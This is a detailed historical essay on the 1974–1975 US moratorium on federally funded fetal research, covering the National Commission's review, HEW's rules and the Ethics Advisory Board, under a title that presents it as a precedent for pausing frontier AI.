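# The 1974 US moratorium on fetal research as a precedent for pausing frontier AI until it is reviewed

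## How Congress came to stop federally funded fetal research, 1972 to 1974

In July 1974 the US Congress forbade the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which funded most federal medical research, to conduct or fund certain experiments on living human fetuses until a new national commission had made recommendations about them. The ban lasted just over ten months, from 12 July 1974 to 21 May 1975. It is relevant to proposals to pause frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) until it has been reviewed, because such a pause has to be started and ended somehow, and Congress wrote one way to do both into law.

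The National Academies' *Fetal Research and Applications* (1994) defines fetal research as research on living fetuses inside or outside the uterus. The definition includes fetuses outside the uterus because a few methods of abortion, chiefly hysterotomy, which resembles a small caesarean, can deliver an intact fetus that still has a heartbeat.

The remaining terms come from *Research on the Fetus* (1975), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (the Commission), which Congress created. The Commission calls the human organism a fetus from implantation in the womb until a physician finds, after delivery, that it is viable or possibly viable, and an infant after that. Viable means likely to survive, with available medical technology, to the point of independent life. A nonviable fetus is alive outside the womb but cannot survive to that point. The Commission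 presumed a fetus nonviable below 20 weeks of gestation and 500 grams. It knew of no well-documented survivor under 24 weeks and 600 grams, but set the figures lower to leave a margin of safety. Therapeutic research is designed to improve the subject's health, and nontherapeutic research is not. Almost all of the dispute from 1972 to 1974 was about nontherapeutic research on fetuses that were dying or that their mothers had decided to abort.

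### Two scandals and a court ruling

The ban was a secondary part of the National Research Act. On 25 July 1972, Jean Heller of the Associated Press reported that the US Public Health Service had spent decades observing syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50* (2024) describes the Act as a direct response to that report and to the congressional hearings that followed. Legislators settled on a commission to write ethical principles and local committees, called institutional review boards, to approve studies before they began.

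Fetal research came into the bill through anti-abortion groups, which had been collecting stories about experiments on aborted fetuses since at least the spring of 1972. The U.S. Senate's hearing record, *Fetal Research, 1974* (1974), reproduces many of these stories. In May 1972, students picketed Stanford over experiments by Robert Goodlin, who had placed aborted fetuses in pressurised, oxygenated liquid to see whether they could breathe through the skin. Goodlin told the students that the experiments had stopped in 1969 for lack of money and that he hoped to resume them. In Pittsburgh, a former hospital nurse testified that she had seen live fetuses packed in ice and rushed to a laboratory.

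On 22 January 1973, the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a constitutional right. Opponents of abortion now had reason to expect more aborted fetuses and more research on them. That June, the magazine *Medical World News* described a study in Helsinki partly funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), HEW's research arm. The investigators had severed the heads of 12 previable fetuses, at 12 to 20 weeks' gestation, and pumped fluid through them to learn which substances the fetal brain can use for energy. Peter Adam, the American on the team, saw no ethical problem, since society had already "declared the fetus dead." Representative Angelo Roncallo of New York had by then introduced a bill that would make any research on a human fetus in a federally supported facility a crime punishable by ten to twenty years in prison.

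NIH had meanwhile begun an informal pause on its own. Its deputy director for science, Robert Berliner, said in April 1973 that it did not support research on live aborted fetuses and was not considering it. By October, according to the *Medical Tribune*, NIH was holding grant proposals for fetal experiments until an advisory committee had reported, and it had negotiated a voluntary end to three projects that combined work on living fetuses in Finland with laboratory work in the United States. This pause was already in place when Congress began to write a formal one, so the formal one required little further change.

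### From a permanent ban to a temporary one

The bill that became the National Research Act, H.R. 7724, began as a programme of research fellowships. The House of Representatives passed its version on 31 May 1973, after members voted 354 to 9 on the floor to add a ban on HEW support for research on a fetus that was outside the uterus and had a beating heart. The Senate passed its version on 11 September, with a ban on research connected with abortion. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who chaired the health subcommittee, had proposed that this ban last only until a national study commission could come up with an alternative.

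The House and Senate bans differed in scope as well as duration. The House ban covered research on a fetus delivered by miscarriage but not on one still in the womb, so it would have allowed a study that gave a drug to a woman awaiting an abortion. The Senate ban prohibited that kind of study but did not cover research on a miscarried fetus.

Sources conflict on how long the House prohibitions would last. The Commission called them permanent, but according to a magazine article from the autumn of 1973, the House restriction applied only to the 1974 fiscal year. The Commission's account is safer to rely on because the Commission had reviewed the committee reports and floor debates. The article may have confused the House amendment with a one-year rider, signed on 16 August 1973, that barred the National Science Foundation from funding research on aborted fetuses with beating hearts.

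California instead adopted a ban with no end date. That same September, its legislature voted, with no one dissenting, to forbid physicians to experiment on live aborted fetuses except to preserve the fetuses' life or health. Physicians who broke the ban could lose their licences. Stanford faculty members asked the legislature to refer the question to a commission of clergy, laymen and scientists, but the legislature refused.

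A conference committee reconciled the House and Senate bills and took the Senate's approach. At the end of June 1974, the Senate passed the final bill 72 to 14 and the House passed it 311 to 10, margins that The Hastings Center notes were enough to override a veto. President Richard Nixon signed the Act on 12 July.

### What section 213 stopped

The ban is one sentence in the Act, the U.S. Congress' *PL93 348*. Until the Commission had made its recommendations on fetal research, the Secretary of HEW could not conduct or fund research, "in the United States or abroad", on a living fetus before or after its induced abortion. The only exception was research meant to assure the survival of that fetus.

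The Act's ban bound only the Secretary of HEW. The department could neither do such research in its own laboratories nor pay others to do it, and the words "or abroad" kept it from funding the research in Finland. Other federal agencies, private foundations, and companies and universities spending their own money could still proceed where state law allowed it. Later writers often miss how narrow the Act was. The Hastings Center's essay says that the requirement for review boards covered all federal research. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who wrote a legal paper for the Commission in the 1970s, pointed out in a comment below the essay that the requirement applied only to HEW's research.

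The ban also applied only to research connected with an abortion. It did not cover research on a fetus in a pregnancy that the woman meant to continue, a miscarried fetus, a dead fetus, or the placenta. The exception for research aimed at the fetus's survival was narrower than one for "therapeutic" research would have been, since a treatment can improve the health of a fetus whose survival is not in doubt. Congress did not define "living" or "fetus" in the section, though it defined "psychosurgery" elsewhere in the same title.

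The most instructive feature of the ban is that it ended when the Commission made recommendations, whatever they were. Congress had asked the Commission to define the circumstances "(if any)" in which HEW might support research on living fetuses. If the Commission had answered "none", section 213 would still have lapsed that day, and the Secretary would have had to decide whether to impose his own ban. If the Commission had deadlocked and recommended nothing, the ban would have stayed in force until Congress passed another law, because the section contained no end date.

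### The clocks

Section 201 gave the Secretary 60 days from enactment, until 10 September 1974, to appoint the Commission's members. Section 202(b) required the Commission to study the nature, extent and purposes of research on living fetuses, and other means of achieving those purposes. Its report was due within four months of the first day of the month after all the members had taken office. If they had all taken office on 10 September, the report would have been due at the end of January 1975.

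Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not swear in the Commission's members until 3 December, which moved the deadline to 30 April 1975 and lengthened the pause by three months without a vote. Weinberger was the official the ban restrained, and the Commission's time began to run only when he swore in its members. The Act set no penalty if he or the Commission was late. The Commission missed its deadline by three weeks, and the ban lasted three weeks longer as a result.

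Section 205 required the Secretary to publish any recommendation from the Commission in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 60 days of receiving it and to invite comments. Within 180 days of publication, he had to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate. He could reject it, but he had to publish his reasons. The statutory moratorium ended when the 60-day period began, so HEW could have gone up to 240 days, or about eight months, with neither a ban from Congress nor new rules.

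### The hearing of 19 July 1974

A week after the signing, Kennedy held a hearing on the new ban. He said his mail showed that people thought it banned all fetal research, when it was "far from it". The four witnesses were Frederick Robbins, who had shared a Nobel Prize for growing polio virus in tissue culture; Richard Behrman, a professor of pediatrics at Columbia; André Hellegers, an obstetrician who directed a bioethics institute at Georgetown; and Patricia Policastro of the U.S. Coalition for Life.

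Much of the morning's discussion concerned one experiment. Robbins and colleagues in Helsinki and at NIH had given live rubella vaccine to 35 women who were about to have abortions, 24 of whom had no immunity, and then found the virus in six placentas and one fetus. Doctors learned from this to avoid vaccinating pregnant women, but the fetuses in the study did not benefit. Hellegers at first thought the ban would not apply, because he took the vaccination to be meant for the fetus's benefit, and Robbins had to correct him. Since even a specialist could misread the case, the confusion in Kennedy's mail is understandable. The study also tests the limits of section 213, because the published report names a private charity as the funder. Under the section's wording, the clearest breach would therefore have been the testing done in NIH's own laboratory.

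Behrman anticipated a heart-lung machine for premature babies whose lungs had failed. The first patients would almost certainly die on it. He thought it more honest to begin with a fetus of perhaps 250 grams that had no chance of living, with the mother's consent and outside monitoring, than to pretend that the machine might save a sick baby. Hellegers did not accept that imminent death made anyone available for experiments. He believed the first patient should be one who stood to gain as much as to lose. He also doubted that a woman who had chosen abortion could consent on behalf of the fetus; Behrman would have let her take part in the decision but not make it alone. More laboratory evidence could not have settled these disagreements of principle, which is a fair argument for sending the question to a mixed commission.

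Kennedy then asked how much research the ban had actually stopped. Nobody had a figure, though Behrman guessed at ten-thousandths of federal health research. Hellegers, who had spent seven years on the NIH bodies that reviewed such grants, could not recall a single funded project of the kind and did not understand the outcry among scientists. Robbins answered that the work was scarce partly because researchers were uneasy about its ethics, and that clear guidelines might lead to more of it. Behrman added that such experiments, however few, came at the step where a finding moves from tissue to a whole human being. Both replies have merit, but they concern research that might have been done later. On this testimony, the moratorium interrupted very little research that HEW was already funding.

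The scientists feared that a ban would become permanent. Robbins told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that laws, once passed, "are difficult to alter", yet he called the deliberation planned under H.R. 7724 highly desirable and complained only that four months was not very long for it. Behrman said his objection to legislated bans was not directed at that bill. He preferred the British approach, in which an advisory group under Sir John Peel had advised against certain experiments for the time being, without a law prohibiting them. The local alternatives were worse, since an ordinance in Robbins's own city of Cleveland forbade experiments on any aborted product of conception, and prosecutors in Boston had charged doctors.

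Those who wanted limits could also accept the arrangement. Policastro supported the Commission and hoped it would prohibit all research on live fetuses except to save their lives. Monsignor James McHugh of the U.S. Catholic Conference argued in a written statement that by funding such experiments, the government approved of them. A funding ban met that objection without the prison terms Roncallo proposed. Both sides could accept a temporary stop because both could still hope to persuade the Commission.

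### HEW's own moratorium

HEW had been writing rules throughout. It issued general regulations on human subjects on 30 May 1974, when, as Capron recalls, it was "scrambling" to show Congress that no legislation was needed. On 23 August it proposed further rules for research on fetuses, prisoners and the institutionalised mentally disabled, and asked for comments. On 27 August it imposed a departmental moratorium on fetal research.

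Section 213 already restricted the Secretary, but the timing of HEW's own moratorium suggests why the department added it. HEW now had draft rules out for comment, and it made little sense to fund projects that the final rules might forbid. The statutory moratorium might lapse before those rules were ready, because it would end on the day the Commission reported. HEW could keep its own moratorium in place until it chose to lift it. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the notice that lifted it, reports that section 213 lapsed on 21 May 1975 and that the departmental moratorium ended on 8 August, when the new rules took effect. For the eleven weeks in between, only the departmental moratorium was in force.

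## The Commission's review of fetal research and its path to the Belmont Report, 1974 to 1979

When Secretary Weinberger swore in the Commission on 3 December 1974, its eleven members had just under five months to advise HEW on whether to fund research on living fetuses, and on what terms. Three members were physicians and two were behavioural scientists, which left the two groups together one seat short of a majority. Three others were lawyers, two were ethicists, and one, Dorothy Height, was president of the National Council of Negro Women. Kenneth Ryan, chief of staff at the Boston Hospital for Women, chaired the Commission.

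The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects devoted seven meetings mainly to the fetus, and many members of the public attended. On one day in February 1975, 23 witnesses testified. Kay Jacobs Katz, whose daughter had died of Tay-Sachs disease, said that only prenatal diagnosis had given her the courage to risk another pregnancy. Monsignor McHugh, who had also written to Kennedy's subcommittee, called a woman's consent to research on a fetus she had decided to abort a mockery. In March, Norman Kretchmer of NIH reported that the agency had supported about 100 projects involving the fetus in fiscal year 1974, at a cost of $3.5 million. Nobody at Kennedy's hearing had been able to give that figure. The ban could have stopped only part of this work, since the total included the monitoring of labour and other work that section 213 allowed.

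Outside contractors did much of the Commission's groundwork. In *Michael Yesley*, a 2004 interview by HEW's successor, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Commission's staff director estimated that perhaps half of its budget went to outside work. For the fetal report, Yale University surveyed the scientific literature, Battelle-Columbus Laboratories studied whether researchers could have done their work without using fetuses, and Behrman's team at Columbia worked out the limits of viability.

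The Commission also requested papers from eight ethicists and philosophers, who disagreed with one another. Joseph Fletcher considered the fetus an "object" until it was born and living independently of its mother's body, and would have allowed research even on a viable aborted fetus if nobody wanted it to survive and the mother consented. Paul Ramsey of Princeton compared the fetus awaiting abortion to a condemned prisoner, and would have barred any research on it that carried a known or uncertain risk. Richard McCormick, a Jesuit, argued that parents may volunteer a child for research with no discernible risk, because the child ought to be willing to help others. LeRoy Walters extended this argument to the fetus in the womb, and would have allowed the same research on a fetus awaiting abortion as on one going to term. The Commission's eventual position was closest to Walters's.

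### What researchers had been doing

The Yale team searched a decade of publications in all languages, wrote to medical schools in the United States and Canada, and read NIH grant applications. It found more than 3,000 citations on fetal research. Over 1,000 papers were about diagnosing disease in the womb, and over 600 were about normal growth. Fewer than 20 reported research on the nonviable fetus.

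Three American investigators had led studies in that last group, two of them while working abroad. The only study of nonviable fetuses outside the womb done in the United States dated from 1963. Its method resembled Goodlin's at Stanford, and one of its 15 fetuses survived for 22 hours. The survey also lists what appears to be the Helsinki study of severed heads, but with eight fetuses rather than the 12 that *Medical World News* reported.

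The experiments that had prompted the bans in Congress were therefore a very small part of published fetal research. A literature search could not find experiments that nobody wrote up, such as those the Pittsburgh nurse had described. The Commission accepted that it might have missed some reports, and said there had been "instances of abuse".

### The Battelle study

To study the alternatives Congress had asked about, Battelle traced the histories of four medical advances to which fetal research had contributed and interviewed scientists who had made them. For each advance, it asked whether animals could have replaced human subjects and whether the advance would have happened under a ban on all fetal research, therapeutic and nontherapeutic.

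The rubella vaccine would have been developed even without research on living fetuses, because its developers weakened the virus in nonhuman cells and tested the vaccine on adults and children. They did not know whether doctors could safely give it to pregnant women, so investigators first tried it on pregnant rhesus monkeys. A slightly weakened rubella virus infected five of six monkey fetuses, but the vaccine virus infected none of six, which suggested that it did not cross the placenta. Research on women awaiting abortion, of the kind discussed at Kennedy's hearing, then showed that the vaccine virus could cross the human placenta. Doctors who trusted the monkey results would have exposed fetuses in wanted pregnancies to it.

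Doctors would probably have learned that the vaccine could infect a fetus even without the planned research. Some doctors vaccinated pregnant women by accident, and several of these women, who had wanted their babies, chose abortion because of the risk. Tissue from their fetuses confirmed the infection. The planned research spared other women that experience. More tests on monkeys would not have helped much, because a substance that doesn't cross the placenta in one species may cross it in another.

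The other three advances depended more heavily on fetal research:

- **Prenatal diagnosis by amniocentesis**, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus through a needle. To recognise an enzyme defect, researchers first had to know the enzyme's normal level in fetal cells. They measured it largely in fluid drawn during abortions, which did nothing for those fetuses. No animal has the same diseases.
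- **Treatment of Rh disease**, in which a mother's immune system destroys the blood of her fetus. From 1963, doctors transfused blood into severely affected fetuses in the womb, which cut stillbirths among affected infants by 60 percent. All the significant fetal research was on fetuses at risk of the disease, and so was therapeutic.
- **Management of respiratory distress syndrome**, which affected about 40,000 American infants a year and killed more than a quarter of them. Researchers sampled amniotic fluid in late pregnancy to learn how its chemistry changes as the lungs mature. The resulting test told doctors when they could safely deliver a baby.

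From this the Commission concluded that a total ban would probably have "significantly delayed or halted indefinitely" progress in these three areas. A ban on nontherapeutic research alone would not have affected the Rh work and might have allowed the lung test, but it would have sharply curtailed amniocentesis. A ban on research before or after induced abortion, roughly what Congress had enacted, would clearly have allowed the lung test but could still have severely curtailed prenatal diagnosis. The finding of three advances in four is therefore evidence against a ban much broader than section 213, and prenatal diagnosis was Battelle's one clear case against a ban like section 213 itself.

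Commissioner Robert Cooke, a physician, objected to the method. He argued that because scientists were judging whether their own kind of work was necessary, they should have set out to disprove that it was. The choice of cases also favored the conclusion that fetal research was necessary, because Battelle looked only at successes to which such research had contributed.

### Recommendations and votes

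The Commission started from three general principles, which it called provisional. Researchers should avoid harm or at least minimise it, treat people fairly by not discriminating between or within classes, and respect the integrity of subjects by requiring informed consent. For this report it added a fourth, respect for the human character of the fetus, but declined to decide whether a fetus is a person. Researchers would also have to complete suitable studies on animals and nonpregnant people first, and show that the knowledge was important and that they could not reasonably get it another way.

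It made 16 recommendations. These were the main ones:

| Recommendation | Vote |
|---|---|
| HEW should encourage therapeutic research on the fetus or the pregnant woman | Unanimous |
| HEW may fund nontherapeutic research on a fetus going to term, at minimal or no risk | Unanimous |
| HEW may fund nontherapeutic research on a fetus awaiting abortion within the same limits, with national review of hard cases | 8 to 1 |
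| HEW may fund nontherapeutic research during abortion, or on a nonviable fetus outside the womb, before 20 weeks and without altering how long the fetus lives, with national review of hard cases | 8 to 1 |
| A father may veto nontherapeutic research on a pregnant woman who expects to have an abortion | 5 to 4 |
| Research on abortion techniques should continue as law and regulation permit | 6 to 2 |
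| HEW should lift the moratorium immediately | 9 to 1 |

The Commission wanted the national review body to include lawyers, physicians and scientists, with adequate representation of women, minority groups and people familiar with different ethical traditions. The body would meet in public and take submissions from anyone. HEW later gave the job of national review to its Ethics Advisory Board.

These terms were looser than those in HEW's August 1974 draft, which would have sent every proposal involving a fetus to a national board and forbidden all nontherapeutic research in anticipation of abortion, even if it carried no risk. Robert Levine, a Yale physician and consultant to the Commission, welcomed the change in *The Impact on Fetal Research of the Report of the National Commission* (1976). He found that the Commission's recommendations did not outright prohibit any research that a responsible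 investigator might propose.

The Commission asked for an immediate end to the moratorium, arguing that researchers had read section 213 too broadly and had halted ethically acceptable work. It did not say how many studies had been halted. If the Commission was right, the witnesses who told Kennedy that the ban affected almost nothing had missed part of its effect, because they were thinking only of the research it legally covered. In practice, the recommendation could affect only HEW's own moratorium.

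### The fetus awaiting abortion

All the commissioners accepted that a woman's decision to have an abortion does not change the status of the fetus, and that only minimal risk is acceptable for a subject who cannot consent. They disagreed about what this implied. Some held that researchers should do nothing to a fetus awaiting abortion that they would not do to one going to term. Others thought the same procedure could pose minimal risk to the fetus awaiting abortion and more than minimal risk to the other, even allowing for women who change their minds. For example, a drug that crosses the placenta might cause an injury that takes two months to develop, which a fetus aborted within two weeks would never suffer.

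Whether the rubella study could be approved depended on the reading. The stricter reading forbids the study, because no ethical investigator would have given the vaccine to a woman who meant to have her baby merely to see whether it infected the fetus. Under the looser reading, a review board could approve it. The commissioners were unable to settle on one reading, and left such cases to the national body to decide one at a time.

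Yesley's recollections help explain how a divided group could still vote 8 to 1. He told HHS that members usually agreed on conclusions far more easily than on the reasons for them, which "drove everyone crazy".

The majority reasoned differently about a fetus during or after abortion. Such a fetus is dying, so it cannot be injured for life, and risk matters less. Respect for a dying subject still matters, and the Commission concluded that researchers must neither shorten nor prolong the fetus's life for the sake of an experiment. This appeared to rule out Behrman's plan to try a heart-lung machine first on a fetus that could not survive. Commissioner Karen Lebacqz, an ethicist, thought that work on an artificial placenta could continue through attempts to save infants who might be viable. She wrote that she would dissent if the rule did stop that work, because a dying fetus could reasonably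 have an interest in a device that would let others like it live.

Lebacqz also pointed out that the Commission's majority had set no limit on risk for the dying fetus because it implicitly accepted that such a fetus feels no pain. Albert Jonsen, the other ethicist, concurred. Experts disagreed about whether the fetus could feel pain. If it could before 20 weeks, Lebacqz would have limited the research to minimal risk and allowed doctors to shorten a painful death. She also warned review boards against calling a risk minimal when they could not assess it. Animal tests of thalidomide had suggested a low risk to people, but the drug later caused massive birth defects.

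### Louisell's dissent

David Louisell, a law professor at Berkeley, published the only dissent. He objected chiefly to the two recommendations on research before, during and after abortion, arguing that both withdrew from some human beings a protection that all others had. He answered the argument that the fetus will die anyway by saying that all of us will die anyway, and that we do not experiment on the aged dying without their consent. He did not think *Roe v. Wade* required a different answer. In his view, the abortion itself satisfied the right to privacy that the Court had protected, and the woman had no further right to have the fetus harmed in an experiment.

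Louisell called national review an "escape hatch". Nobody had stated a principle for when the reviewers should make an exception, and he doubted that anyone could. Levine admired this arrangement for its flexibility. They disagreed about whether a board can be trusted with a question that its creators could not answer. The Commission's report contains little to reassure Louisell on that point beyond the board's mixed membership and open meetings.

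Louisell added that the research would give scientists and society a stake in abortion. He found the Battelle study unconvincing because most of the research it listed as necessary could count as therapeutic or noninvasive. He also opposed the recommendation to lift the moratorium because he thought Congress should decide on so large a change in public morality. The Secretary nonetheless adopted the recommendations almost unchanged in August 1975 (Louisell, Lebacqz and colleagues, 1975, *Fetal Research*).

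### From provisional principles to the Belmont Report

Congress had also asked the Commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern all research on human subjects. Logically this work should have come first, but the deadline for the fetal report reversed the order. The Commission complained that it had to make recommendations on fetal research before it had studied the nature of research, its basic principles, informed consent or the review system.

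The Commission turned to the ethical principles in February 1976, at a retreat at the Belmont Conference Center. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) reconstructs the discussion from the transcript. Lebacqz proposed seven principles, including respect for self-determination, several duties to help and not to harm, and two kinds of justice. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the Commission, added the protection of the weak. Joseph Brady, one of the behavioural scientists, then reduced the list to beneficence, freedom and justice. Toulmin wrote the first draft and his successor, Tom Beauchamp, revised it. Over two years of discussion, "freedom" became "respect for persons". The Commission approved the text in June 1978, and the government published it in April 1979 as the Belmont Report.

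Each of its three principles has a forerunner in the fetal report:

| Fetal report, 1975 | Belmont Report, 1979 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid or minimise harm | Beneficence | Adds a duty to produce benefits |
| Treat people fairly, without discrimination | Justice | Asks who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it |
| Respect integrity by requiring informed consent | Respect for persons | Adds protection for people who cannot decide for themselves |

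The change in the last row matters most for fetal research. A fetus cannot give informed consent, so in 1975 the third principle could apply to it only through its parents, and the Commission needed a separate principle about the fetus's human character. The Commission later defined respect for persons to cover subjects who lack autonomy as well as those who have it. If it had held that view in 1975, it would have had a more general basis for protecting a subject who could not consent, but it would still have had to decide whether a fetus counts as a person.

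The Commission later studied prisoners, children and people in mental institutions, and made recommendations on each group for HEW to turn into rules. In *Robert Levine*, another of HHS's 2004 interviews, Levine recalls that HEW tried to change the proposals on children drastically, and that the Commission, still in office, objected and prevailed. HHS issued the rules on children in 1983. The Commission had disbanded before HEW finished the rules for people in mental institutions, and Levine thinks this is why they never appeared.

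Sources disagree about how much the Belmont Report itself contributed. Yesley regarded it at the time as an "add-on", and Levine points out that none of its text is in the regulations, which came from the Commission's specific recommendations. Nagai and colleagues find that it did not shape the core of the 1981 rules on ethical review but did shape the questions NIH later asked about gene therapy proposals. HHS, however, describes the report's three principles as still the basis of its regulations. Dyck Brian and Cook‐Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*, credit the Commission's reports as a whole with an enormous practical impact, which is easier to show than the influence of any one report. The fetal report went into regulation before the Belmont Report existed.

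### What the haste preserved

Levine believed that the order of work had done lasting damage. The fetal report sorted all research into therapeutic and nontherapeutic, which Levine called a "spurious distinction" in his 1976 article. Many studies are both. In a placebo-controlled drug trial, the patients on placebo receive something that nobody expects to treat them. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code, would class that part of the trial as nontherapeutic and require its subjects to be healthy or have an unrelated illness. Read strictly, the code would also forbid research into the causes of a disease on the people who have it.

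Levine proposed to judge each component of a study separately. A trial of blood transfusion for sick fetuses, for example, includes an unproven treatment, and doctors should decide whether to use it as they would any other treatment, by comparing it with the alternatives for that patient. The trial may also include extra blood samples that produce general knowledge but do not help the patient, and reviewers should decide separately whether their risks are justified.

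The criticism applies most strongly to the Commission's most permissive recommendation, on therapeutic research on the fetus. That recommendation set no explicit limit on risk, so the extra samples could be allowed as therapeutic along with the transfusion. The distinction did less harm in the disputed cases, because a study of a fetus about to be aborted usually has no therapeutic component.

Levine thought the Commission might not have kept the terms if it had been able to study the general questions first. Nobody can test that, and he had an interest in the answer because he had drafted the definitions of research and practice that replaced them. But the timing supports him. The Commission began work on those definitions in early 1976, and its report on prisoners that year did not use the old terms. The rules on fetal research still used them. In 2004 Levine told HHS that everybody had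 known those rules made no sense, but that it took the department years to rewrite them.

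## What happened to the research after the moratorium, 1975 to 2026

The statutory moratorium ended on 21 May 1975, after 313 days. For the first 144 of those days, the Commission had no members. HEW's own moratorium overlapped with the statutory one, running for 346 days from 27 August 1974 to 8 August 1975. A researcher who needed HEW funding for work covered by both therefore waited 392 days, of which the Commission's review took up 169.

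HEW then took 79 days to respond. It published the recommendations 19 days after the Act's deadline but decided on them much sooner than it had to. The final rules appeared in the same issue of the Federal Register as the recommendations and took effect immediately, so public comments on the recommendations could lead only to later amendments.

### HEW's rules of August 1975

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) adopted most of the Commission's proposals. It reasoned that the Commission existed to represent the community's best judgment and had already considered every argument in the public comments on HEW's own draft. But HEW tightened the rule on fathers. The Commission would have allowed some research if the father did not object. HEW thought the best way to confirm that he did not object was to ask him, so it required his consent if he could reasonably be found. It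 made exceptions for research that served the woman's own health needs and for pregnancies that resulted from rape.

HEW loosened the Commission's ban on prolonging the life of a nonviable fetus outside the womb. The Secretary was persuaded that research on these fetuses had helped doctors save smaller and smaller babies, so he made an exception for work on new methods of enabling a fetus to survive to viability. The exception addressed Lebacqz's worry about the artificial placenta, and it probably covered the heart-lung machine that Behrman had described to Kennedy's subcommittee.

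The provision for an Ethics Advisory Board had the longest-lasting consequences. Local review boards could handle research that clearly met the rules and carried minimal or no risk. If a proposal raised an ethical problem, or if officials were unsure how the rules applied to it, HEW could not fund it until the Ethics Advisory Board had given its advice. The Board would also advise on requests to waive a rule.

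HEW required the Board's advice on every proposal for research on human in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg is fertilised outside the body. HEW had kept this requirement from its 1974 draft, and the Commission had made no recommendation about IVF. Whenever there was no Board, therefore, HEW could not fund IVF research.

### What the pause cost

The Commission did not say how many acceptable studies it believed the ban had halted. The best figures come from Levine's 1976 article. In March 1976, NIH's Office for Protection from Research Risks went through every proposal for research on the fetus that NIH had received since July 1974 and found three. All three were requests to continue or renew existing projects, and all were therapeutic. Two used ultrasound to measure the fetus, and one gave blood transfusions to severely anaemic fetuses in the womb. As of 13 December 1976, NIH had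 funded no new applications since the moratorium began.

Levine's three proposals can't be compared directly with the 100 or so projects that Kretchmer had reported to the Commission for fiscal year 1974, because the two figures count different things. NIH separated research "on" the fetus, in which an instrument, a drug, an X-ray or ultrasound reaches the fetus itself, from research "involving" the fetus, in which the subject is the pregnant woman. Levine's three proposals were for research on the fetus, while Kretchmer's total included both kinds. Levine gives no figure for research on the fetus before July 1974, so his article doesn't show how far the number fell. Even a figure for the year before would be a poor baseline, because NIH was already holding back grant proposals in 1973.

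Levine's explanation of how a ten-month pause could do lasting damage is more persuasive than his numbers. A research team needs trained people, laboratory space and expensive instruments, and a university won't leave these idle while it waits for a commission. Some institutions gave the space to projects with safer funding. When the moratorium ended, investigators had to apply for money and space again. Researchers had also counted on steady support from large contracts that NIH was in the final stages of planning. These were to develop techniques such as fetoscopy, in which a doctor examines the fetus through an instrument passed into the womb. According to Levine, several substantial research operations were broken up, and their leaders were reluctant to start again.

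Levine wrote as a physician-investigator with a stake in the issue, and he thought HEW's drafts were insulting to researchers. He also doesn't name any of the teams that broke up. His counts are more reliable, because he got them from the director of the NIH office that had done the review. But other events were also discouraging fetal research at the time, and Levine describes them at length.

HEW first published draft rules in November 1973, received 450 responses and revised the draft in August 1974. Levine reports that many investigators behaved as if the proposed ban on research before an abortion were already law, and that such research fell sharply soon after the drafts appeared.

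In 1973 doctors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had given two antibiotics to women about to have abortions, to learn which better reached the fetus and might treat infections such as syphilis. The women had agreed to take the drugs, but nobody had asked them specifically about tests on the aborted fetuses. In April 1974 the doctors were indicted in Boston under an 1814 grave-robbing statute. They were still awaiting trial when Levine wrote, and Massachusetts had by then made this kind of research a felony. According to the National Academies, the charges were later dismissed.

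While searching for the fetuses from that study, investigators for the prosecutor found one that Kenneth Edelin, another Boston doctor, had aborted. A jury convicted Edelin of manslaughter in February 1975, although witnesses disagreed about whether the fetus had shown signs of life. The state's highest court set the conviction aside in December 1976. By then many doctors had switched to abortion methods that left no chance of a living fetus. *Roe v. Wade* had already led women to have abortions earlier in pregnancy. Levine was told that the supply of large, intact fetuses in 1976 was about a quarter of what it had been before 1973.

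State laws continued to restrict fetal research after the federal government lifted its funding ban. According to figures presented at the National Academies' conference in 1994, 24 states had statutes on fetal research. Twelve of them prohibited or seriously restricted general scientific research on a fetus in the womb, and 18 prohibited it on a fetus outside the womb.

Sixteen months after the moratorium ended in August 1975, applications had not recovered, as they should have if it had been the main obstacle. Lasting damage, as Levine saw it, could explain this, but so could the prosecutions, the state laws and the missing Ethics Advisory Board, none of which ended with the moratorium. Levine thought it "quite impossible" to isolate the effect of the Commission, and the same difficulty applies to the moratorium. The pause probably prevented some research, most plausibly in fetoscopy, but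 there is no sound estimate of how much.

### The Ethics Advisory Board and IVF

HEW had still not appointed the Board by December 1976. Levine suggested this was one reason nobody was submitting the more contentious proposals, since investigators knew there was no one to review them.

The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) dates the Board's appointment to September 1977. Other sources give 1978, perhaps counting from its first meeting. The Board described the two years without it as a "de facto moratorium" on federally supported IVF research. Congress had not voted for this moratorium, and the Commission had not recommended it. HEW had paid little attention to IVF in the early 1970s, partly because few people expected a successful transfer of a human embryo to the womb soon.

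In 1977, Vanderbilt University applied for money to study IVF. HEW's scientific reviewers approved the project, and in May 1978 the Board agreed to consider it. That summer, the first baby conceived by IVF was born in England, and the new Secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the Board to examine the whole field. The Board held eleven public hearings around the country and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions. One Board member was Richard McCormick, the Jesuit who had written a paper on fetal research for the Commission.

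On 4 May 1979 the Board found IVF research "acceptable from an ethical standpoint", by which it meant ethically defensible but still open to legitimate dispute. Its conditions were that researchers study chiefly whether the procedure was safe and effective, obtain informed consent from egg and sperm donors, keep no embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation, and transfer embryos only for married couples. The Board declined to say whether the government should pay for such work, and it sent Vanderbilt's application back for NIH to check against these conditions.

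HEW did not fund the project. The department, by then renamed HHS, let the Board's charter expire in 1980. The Board approved no specific application for IVF research, according to Boonstra's *Human Embryo and Fetal Research*, an overview for the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights. The National Academies record that the Board did issue one waiver for fetal research, for a study of whether fetal blood samples could reveal sickle cell anaemia before birth.

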